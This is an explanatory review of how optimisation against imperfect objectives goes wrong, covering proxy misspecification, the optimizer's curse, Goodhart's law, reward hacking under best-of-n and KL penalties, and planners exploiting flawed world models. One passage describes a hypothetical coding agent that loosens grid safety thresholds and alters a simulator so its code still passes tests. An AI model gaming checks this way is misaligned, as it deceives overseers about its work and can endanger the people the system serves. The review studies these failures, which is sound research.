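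The unequal weights do little harm by themselves. Suppose the owner's utility is the sum of the logarithms, and the proxy is also a sum of logarithms, but weighted 0.4 on A and 0.2 on each of the others. The robot then allocates 40 units to A and 20 to each of the others, which gives a utility of 12.68, against a maximum of 12.88. The linear proxy fails because it has no diminishing returns, so the hundredth unit of A adds as much to the proxy as the first.

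Cross and colleagues prove a result about proxies that rise with every attribute people care about. It concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. When the set of possible states is bounded, some such proxy leads to a result worth no more than a given amount if and only if some state on the frontier is worth no more than that.

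One example is an agent that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients cost more, so a fixed budget buys either a few good meals or many poor ones. At one extreme of this trade-off, the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. Some proxy that increases with both quantities is highest at that point. An agent that maximises such a proxy wastes none of the budget, but it can still choose a balance that the owner would hate.

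The same paper also considers proxies that match human values in nearly every state. In one example, a railway junction has two switches with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The proxy has the same values for the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, so an agent that maximises the proxy will cause the crash. More generally, if people regard no state as perfect, a proxy that is wrong only in giving the worst state a perfect score will lead such an agent to choose that state.

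Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. Someone who compared the proxy with human judgement at 1,000 random settings would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of checking the faulty one. An agent that can search all the settings would choose it every time.

Cross and colleagues are clear that these proofs show only that harmful proxies exist, not how often training would produce one. The proxies in the proofs are contrived. For continuous states, the proof adds a very narrow spike to the score at exactly the state people like least. The researchers expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe would require a model of which proxies training tends to produce, and the paper does not have one.

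### How many bits would a safe objective need?

Another measure of incompleteness is how much information a designer would have to give an AI system before full optimisation became safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a lower bound on this amount, in bits.

A consequentialist objective scores outcomes and ignores how the system brought them about. Developers can instead score actions directly, as when they train a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the system free to use any method that reaches a high-scoring outcome.

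Suppose an electricity company has a coding agent maintain its grid software. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and protective equipment shuts down. A capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed. This might cause a catastrophic blackout. An agent that took random actions would be much safer, because it would probably never produce a code change that anyone accepted. The company could rule out this failure once it thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

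Their bound depends on three quantities.

- The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring the outcome about. The designer doesn't know the environment in advance, so the bound uses an average over possible environments. Call the largest such average p.
- The primordial value is what people would get, on average, if a very capable agent maximised an objective that had nothing to do with their wishes. The bound adds half a standard deviation to it. Call the total q.
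- The safety threshold, t, is the value below which a result counts as catastrophic. It lies between q and what people would get from an agent that knew nothing and did nothing much.

On these definitions, the information the objective carries about what the designer wants must be at least

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))] bits.

The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one of which lands heads with probability t and the other with probability q.

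The formula can be explained with a simplified case in which there are a million groups of outcomes and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to write the objective before the agent discovers which group that is. The agent will then choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. For the agent to do well on average, the top-scoring outcome has to be good in a large share of the million groups. The designer therefore has to supply something like a contingency plan with a million entries, each of which takes a few bits to specify.

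Suppose t is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million. The part in brackets is then 3.98 bits, so the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is roughly the plain text of a novel. A person who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 4 million of them. That would be expensive, but a large AI company could afford it.

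Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they have far more extreme values in mind. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would total millions or billions of terabytes.

This estimate holds only if good outcomes are extremely rare. Reducing q from a thousandth to a millionth raises the number of bits required for each entry only from 4 to 9, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/q. For an entry to require a terabyte, q would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That value is plausible if outcomes are arbitrary strings of data, since almost no random string describes a working electricity grid. But narrowing the futures down to safe ones may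 take very few bits, even though describing one exact future takes many. If one future in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes about ten bits, however long its full description is.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that people object to a blackout on Monday would reveal nothing about whether they object to one on Tuesday. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and offer a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, so an agent that learns the value of one learns the value of them all. Different cells remain independent. The bound has the same form, but uses the attainability of a cell instead of that of a single outcome.

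The bound would shrink if a large cell were much easier to reach than a single outcome, but Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme case, each action has one certain result, and a cell's outcomes are either all attainable or all out of reach. A cell is then no easier to reach than any one of its outcomes, so the bound stays as large as before.

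The answer depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others in its cell. A cell of a thousand outcomes is then attainable about 0.1 per cent of the time, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 4,000. With 5 million outcomes in a cell, at least one is attainable more than 99 per cent of the time, and the bound is about 4 bits. Real outcomes presumably fall somewhere between the two assumptions, but the range is enormous.

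The assumption that cells are independent is also hard to accept. Someone who learns that people object to deaths in a blackout has also learned something about how they view fires and floods. The theorem also assumes that the range of attainable outcomes carries no information about what people want, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives good reasons to expect the present state of the world to carry such information. For instance, people need the oxygen in the atmosphere because humans evolved there.

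The bound is a strong argument against trying to specify good outcomes one at a time. It is a much weaker argument that a safe objective is impossible to specify, because an AI system that generalises well from examples might need far fewer bits. Marklund and colleagues leave it to later work to treat generalisation more fully. They prove that limiting an agent's capabilities in the right way can let it do some good even with a poor objective.

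### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can also go wrong when a designer adds something that is useful only as a means to another goal. Suppose a person chooses vegetables over ice cream. They may like vegetables, or they may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes the first will cook more vegetables, when it would have done better to look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines how much harm this confusion can cause.

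The paper's main example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and after reaching the goal it returns to the ordinary state. Its attempts to leave the ordinary state rarely succeed.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1 per cent chance of success. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. This is the highest average the agent can achieve. The lowest is −1 per step, which it gets by staying in the intermediate state for ever.

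Now suppose the designer, wanting to encourage progress, gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. A full cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or 0.21 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so an agent that maximises the new reward stays there and gets the worst possible result under the true reward. Any intermediate reward above about 0.2, only 1 per cent of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

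The paper's Theorem 1 covers proxies that mix the true reward with the value function, which also counts the rewards a state is likely to lead to. However small the value function's fixed share, an agent that maximises the mixture ends up with −1 per step if the goal's reward is large enough and the ordinary state is hard enough to leave.

Developers can produce this mixture without intending to. A common method for learning a reward from human choices treats each choice as evidence of how much the person likes a state for its own sake. But people also choose states for what they lead to. In a simplified setting, Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns the value function, apart from a constant. They describe a hypothetical AI therapist that learns from professional transcripts to reward short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion. The therapist could collect that reward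 indefinitely without ever moving on to the longer periods that a cure requires.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, but the researchers identify two features that would make other environments vulnerable. High-reward states are hard to revisit often, and at least one easily revisited state has a low reward itself but leads to high-reward states. Therapy has both features, since patients stop coming once they are cured.

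The geometry of the timetable problem explains why such a small error can do so much damage. The ways an agent can divide its time among the three states form a triangle. The average reward is a weighted sum of the time shares, so the best policy is at a corner. When the agent can rarely reach the goal, the triangle is nearly flat, and a slight change in the rewards moves the best policy to a distant corner. In the school example, raising the value of reading from 2.9 to 3.1 points an hour would replace 30 hours of maths with 30 hours of reading.

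## What happens when a search selects on a score that contains errors?

A score can count everything people care about, with the right weights, and still be wrong about particular candidates. A reward model, for example, learns from a limited number of human judgements, so it rates some answers too high and others too low. These errors may cancel out across all the answers it scores, but not across the answers a search selects, because choosing the highest scores favours answers that were rated too high.

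### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three building projects are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and picks the project with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen project is worth 0.85 less than expected on average, even though none of the individual estimates is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

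The proof takes three steps.

1. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best.
2. The estimates are unbiased, so on average the estimate for the best option equals its true value.
3. The winning estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option, and the chosen option can't be worth more than that.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart. If the three true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best project 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are three units apart, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these numbers to correct their original paper, where a simulation error had made the disappointment look much smaller.

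Bidders at auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the one who overestimated the item most. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply this "winner's curse" to best-of-n sampling. The curse also affects robots that choose among candidate actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the number of candidates grows, selection increasingly favours those with over-optimistic predicted scores.

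Investors ran into this problem decades earlier. A standard portfolio program takes estimates of each asset's return and risk and computes the best mix. It tends to allocate too much to assets whose returns are overestimated or whose risks are underestimated. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that such programs tend to maximise the effects of errors in their inputs, and that without constraints they can do worse than splitting the money equally. Michaud still preferred them to many ad hoc methods. The claim remains disputed, and Michaud (2019) was still replying to a 2006 article by Kritzman that had dismissed it as hype.

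### Why the search can still be worth doing

Disappointment is not the same as harm. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. True value and error then contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any given score is true value:

expected true value = score / 2.

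The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.18, made up of 1.09 of true value and 1.09 of error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 averages 4.58, made up of 2.29 of each. The larger search therefore more than doubles both the true value and the error. A user who trusted the score would think the winner was, on average, twice as good as it is, but would still be right to prefer the larger search.

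Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which here means reducing each score to its expected true value before using it. If the scores are equally reliable, this removes the disappointment but doesn't change the winner, because halving every score keeps them in the same order. If some scores are less reliable than others, the winner can change. A score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 1 implies an expected true value of 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error of standard deviation 3 implies only 0.4, so the option that scored 3 is the better choice.

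### Light and heavy tails

The result depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In symbols,

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

Normal distributions are light-tailed. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

Keep the true values standard normal, but suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. One error in 100 is then larger than 10, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. (These errors average 2 instead of 0, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect who wins.)

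| Number of candidates | Winner's average true value, normal errors | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.003 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, searching through about ten candidates gives the best result. Among a million candidates, the largest error is typically about 1,200 and the second largest about 770, while nearly all the true values lie between −5 and 5. The candidate with the largest error therefore gets the highest score whatever its true value, so on average it is no better than a random pick. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a related result for power laws. If the error has a thicker tail than the goal, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest scores.

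The results differ because, once errors are large, each extra unit of error is much less likely under a normal distribution than under a power law. With normal errors, an error of 11 is about 36,000 times less likely than one of 10, so a very high score almost has to come partly from true value. With the power law above, an error of 1,001 is nearly as likely as one of 1,000, so error alone can explain any score, and an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

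The Laplace distribution lies between these, with tails that fall by a constant factor per unit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens in each case when true value has an upper limit and the errors are independent of true value. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one before the error is added. As best-of-n draws more answers, the share of selected answers that are right approaches 100 per cent with normal errors and 50 per cent with heavy-tailed ones. With Laplace errors of scale 1, it levels off at 73 per cent.

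Light tails do not help if the bad candidates have the noisier scores. Suppose right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, all normally distributed. The scorer ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one about 67 per cent of the time, but at a score of 5, wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 65 to one. A large enough search will therefore almost always return a wrong answer, which is worse than choosing at random. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, a larger search did harm even though the scorer ranked pairs correctly 82.8 per cent of the time.

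### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers discuss such failures under the name Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart, also called the optimizer's curse, occurs because selecting for a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, by using Bayesian estimates.

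In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches candidates for which the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. The garden robot's score failed this way, since fewer steps had meant a better route among the paths the couriers used. Some researchers explain reward-model failures similarly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, starts from the idea that the errors come from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

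Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the world, not just select from it. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without improving learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

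Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In a story Manheim and Garrabrant retell, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The models in the 2022 paper on scaling laws were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so adversarial Goodhart was not expected there. The paper warned that more capable systems might manipulate the reward model, and that its results might then stop holding.

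These categories sort failures by cause, not by size. Heavy-tailed, independent errors fit the definition of regressional Goodhart, yet they can cancel the whole benefit of a search. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart uses normal errors, and with those the expected true value keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

### What best-of-n can and cannot reach

Best-of-n is simple enough to analyse exactly. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, according to the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's rank is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the base policy is the average of the logarithm of that density:

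KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.40 nats (natural-log units) for n = 10 and 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits, for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. The formula is accurate when every answer is so unlikely that the n draws rarely contain repeats.

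A second bound is easier to prove and often more useful. If an answer has probability p under the base policy, best-of-n returns it with probability at most n × p, because at least one of the n draws must produce it. Best-of-1,000 therefore returns any particular one-in-a-billion answer with probability at most one in a million, no matter how high its reward model score is.

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. A different policy with the same divergence as best-of-1,000 (5.91 nats) could produce that one-in-a-billion answer about 31 per cent of the time. The limit of a factor of n applies to best-of-n sampling, not to methods such as reinforcement learning and hill-climbing.

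For common failures, what matters is how true value varies with rank. If Q(u) is the average true value of answers at rank u, the average true value of the winner is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, over u from 0 to 1.

When best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, about half of its picks come from the top 1 per cent of answers as ranked by the reward model. A reward model can therefore be accurate for 99 per cent of answers and still choose badly, if its errors fall in that top 1 per cent.

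*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can be accurate on average and still misjudge the best answer. The paper measures a reward model by its mean squared error on the base policy's answers. Suppose the best answer has a probability of one in 10,000, values run from 0 to 1 and the mean squared error is 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. A model could have that error if it scored the best answer completely wrong and every other answer perfectly. Huang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, any selection method loses at least 0.25 in the worst case, however much computing it uses. They also prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold.

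For some patterns of errors, the average true value V(n) turns more than once as n grows, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' statement that it turns at most once. The best n would be easy to find if their statement always held. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has at most as many turns as Q, and Q can have several.

In the example with standard normal values and errors, suppose one candidate in 1,000 also has a flaw that adds 20 points to its score. The winner's average true value is about 1.6 with 100 candidates. It drops to about 0.6 with 3,000, when the winner is usually one of a few flawed candidates. With 100,000 candidates, there are about 100 flawed ones, and the highest-scoring of those has an average true value of about 1.8. A developer who tested only 100 and 3,000 candidates would conclude that more search makes results worse, and one who tested only 100 and 100,000 would miss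 the drop.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The model maximises

average score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model's errors stay small while the trained model stays close to the base policy.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this hope can fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and KL divergences arbitrarily close to zero.

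The construction makes extreme scores slightly more common by raising the probability of exceeding a very high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average score rises by at least about c, since a share c/t of outputs now scores more than t. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. If the tail is heavy, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

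For instance, suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x². Raising the probability of a score above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds about 20 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of only 0.00015 nats. With standard normal scores, adding 20 to the average would require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

A policy built this way behaves almost exactly like the base policy, except that it occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence from the base policy can barely change its average. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the model becomes no more useful than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem describes a complete loss of benefit, not a disaster.

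The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both become very large, and true value might then rise too. They consider failure more likely if developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, because the model could then raise its score the most by making its rare, overrated outputs more extreme.

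They also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true value rise without limit. The result depends on independence. In one of their counterexamples, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but are large only for mediocre candidates, so the highest scores go to mediocre candidates and the benefit disappears.

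The tail of the score matters less for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Replacing every score with its logarithm, or squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order, leaves the same winner. Squeezing the scores can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty, because scores with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail. So a developer who limits the reward this way may prevent catastrophic Goodhart in training without changing which output best-of-n selects.

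### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

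Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also ran an optimiser that looked for token sequences with very high scores. The best one it found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The theorem needs a much larger gain for far fewer nats. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so no search can rule out a heavy tail among them.

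These tests measured only the scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since it would be unusual for a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true value to cancel out. Nobody has established that the errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't. In earlier experiments, true value fell as optimisation continued, which shouldn't happen with independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that the features that earn undeserved points also make answers worse.

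Heavy tails in reward models are still mostly an assumption. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a different measure of distance, Rényi divergence, can limit the damage where KL divergence fails, but they constructed the heavy tails in their controlled experiments. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, report that a real reward model's scores have heavy tails on some prompts and light tails on others. However, their scores lie between 0 and 1, and by "heavy tail" they mean that many answers score close to the maximum, so their finding is not evidence for the kind of tail in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

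Gui and colleagues measured how often the top-scoring answers are right, which is more directly relevant to best-of-n. They used public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. In three of them, picking the highest-scoring answer gave worse results on average than picking one at random, however many answers there were to choose from.

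This is good evidence that errors at the top are uncommon in searches of up to 32 answers, but very weak evidence about larger searches. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the highest-ranked fraction δ of answers can change the average result of best-of-n by at most n × δ, as a fraction of the full range of values. A flaw confined to the top one in a million answers would change the average result of a 32-answer search by at most 0.003 per cent of that range, but it could decide almost every search through ten million answers.

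## What goes wrong when a planner relies on its own imperfect model?

Suppose the garden robot's map contains mistakes. If it shows a hedge where there is a gap, the robot takes a longer route than necessary, and probably nobody notices. If it shows a gap where there is a hedge, every route through that gap looks short, so a robot that searches the whole map will choose one and walk into the hedge. Even if the two mistakes are equally common, a search for the shortest route leads the robot towards false gaps rather than false hedges, because a false gap makes a blocked route look short.

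This is another case of the optimizer's curse, except that a planner can misjudge what will happen as well as how good it would be. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call the result "planner overfitting" in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many researchers now call it model exploitation.

### Where errors enter a planning step

MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns a model of each game it plays, along with a value function and a policy (a rule for choosing actions). It looks ahead by running a fixed number of simulations, each consisting of the first four stages below, and then acts (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

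1. Expand. The program follows a branch of its search tree until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. The learned policy steers it towards actions that are usually good, so it may never examine a good action that the policy rates very low.
2. Predict. The model predicts the reward and the next situation. Any error carries forward, because the next prediction starts from this one.
3. Evaluate. The value function gives an estimate for that situation, which is least reliable if such situations were rare in training.
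4. Back up. The program passes the estimate back along the branch and updates the average for every action on it. An overestimate deep in the tree therefore raises the rating of the action that leads there.
5. Choose. The program favours the actions it explored most, which are partly the ones it overrated.

Many chess programs score a position by its best move instead of an average over its moves, which can turn rare errors into common ones. Suppose all ten available moves lose, and for each move the program has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as a win. The program will find at least one apparent win about 65 per cent of the time.

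### How errors grow with the horizon

A planner that looks further ahead relies on more predictions. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next situation are never off by more than δ for any event. Prediction and reality then part ways with a probability of at most δ at each step, so the chance that they have parted after t steps is at most tδ. Once they have, each further step can add an error of up to 1. Over H steps, the predicted total reward of a policy is therefore wrong by at most

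δ × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = δ × H(H − 1)/2.

This is a simple version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. If δ is one in a thousand, the error is at most 0.045 over 10 steps and about 5 over 100 steps. A horizon ten times as long allows an error about 110 times as large.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies a sharper form of the lemma to rankings. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the second is actually better. When a planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable in this sense, though the misranked policies may differ by a trivial amount.

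The paper's limit on larger mistakes is more useful. A planner that multiplies rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The model cannot prefer a policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε, provided that

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

If δ is 0.001 and the tolerance is 0.1, the planner can safely look about 10 steps ahead. To look 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, it needs a model a hundred times as accurate. These figures assume the worst case, and real errors may be much smaller. But δ has to hold for every situation and action, while developers usually measure a model's average error on situations like those in its training data, and a wide search can easily reach situations unlike them.

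### Search budgets in MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. MuZero used 10 to 150 simulations per move, depending on the task. They then tested the trained programs with other numbers of simulations on every task except Go.

Programs that searched with their usual budget scored 7.4 percentage points higher than programs that followed the learned policy without searching. But with 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the usual-budget result. Scores rose slightly in Sokoban and one control task, and fell in the small Pac-Man game. Large budgets during training also hurt performance in many of the tasks.

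Limiting the search tree to two steps during training still gave reasonable results, even in Go. Deeper trees improved results in Go, Sokoban and two other tasks, but worsened them in the small Pac-Man game.

To test whether the learned model caused the decline, the researchers replaced it with the game's real simulator. In unfamiliar Pac-Man mazes, scores with the learned model fell sharply beyond 125 simulations, while scores with the simulator began to fall only at 3,125. Better predictions delayed the decline but did not prevent it, which suggests there were errors in the value function and the policy.

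A second experiment used breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn instead of following the policy's suggestions. Performance collapsed even when the simulator's predictions were perfect. With five simulations, the program scored each of Sokoban's five possible actions once and picked the highest, which worked much worse than not searching at all. This is probably because the value function has its largest errors on actions the policy rarely takes, which search guided by the policy had avoided.

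Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020), in *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, also found that a moderate amount of planning works best, but for a different reason. They gave a similar program a perfect model and a fixed amount of computing time for planning, learning and acting together. For balancing a pole, 8 simulations per action worked best, and for each of two driving tasks, 32 did. In one of the driving tasks, the program completed 332 practice episodes with 32 simulations per action but only 93 with 128, so it had less experience to learn from. This is a good reason to limit planning during training, but it isn't evidence of model exploitation.

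Extra search can also make no difference. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, built a MuZero-style planner for spreading influence through a network. Its average reward was 322 with 50 simulations and 324 with 200, a gap within the margin of error.

### Plans that work only in the model

The most direct recent evidence comes from world models, neural networks that predict, in compressed form, what a camera will show after a series of actions. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested three published world models. One of the planners it used draws 300 random action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted endings are closest to a picture of the goal. It then draws 300 new sequences that resemble those 30 and repeats the process, normally for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers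 carried out the current plan in a simulator to see whether it worked.

In a task called Wall, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The planner succeeded on 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds of planning, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, yet the predicted distance from the goal kept falling over the first 30 rounds. At round 10, about 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two candidate plans carried over to the simulator. By round 20 only 44 per cent did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

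The effect is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent.

They traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the published training data. In the pictures, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving one. The model therefore predicts half the real movement, and the search found oversized actions that look right only because of that error. Success after 30 rounds rose to 82 per cent when they corrected the positions and trained the model further, and to 52 per cent when they just restricted actions to the range in the training data.

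Tian and colleagues' repair leaves the model unchanged. A small second network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted situation to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that total. Success on Wall rose to 76 per cent, with little extra computing. The repair brought no significant gain in the six combinations where the planner had rarely lost a solved problem.

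An agent that can stop and plan again is also less vulnerable to its model's errors. On Wall, with searches of 10 rounds, the success rate reached 88 per cent by the second plan without any repair. A single long search is a harsher test than most robots face, but replanning can't undo a first step that breaks something.

Other studies differ in how much exploitation they find. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that extra optimisation in a simulated maze mainly improved the model's score and did little to improve the executed plan. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its future reward by nearly the same amount. A gradient-based planner showed no sign of exploiting the model more than planners that sampled at random.

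Using several models helps only partly. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner found actions that its model predicted would let a simulated humanoid float in mid-air, and combining several models was not enough to stop the planner from exploiting such errors. On the Wall task, penalising plans on which five models disagreed gave 61 per cent success. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead trains the model on situations and actions changed slightly in the ways that most increase its prediction error, which made the search for plans more stable.

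### Lookahead pathology

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial board games in which deeper search led to worse moves, an effect known as lookahead pathology. In these games, knowing who wins from one final position gives no information about the positions next to it. In chess, by contrast, looking further ahead was a key reason for Deep Blue's strength.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews explanations for lookahead pathology. A 2010 analysis by Nau and others found that the effect is strongest when players have many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation distinguishes only a few levels of quality. Most real games don't show the effect, but some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah do.

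Nguyen and Ramanujan then tested whether the effect also occurs in Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes MuZero's search. They invented games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability, called the "critical rate". For each setting, they generated 500 games and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. When the critical rate was 1, larger searches chose worse moves regardless of the other settings. When it was 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

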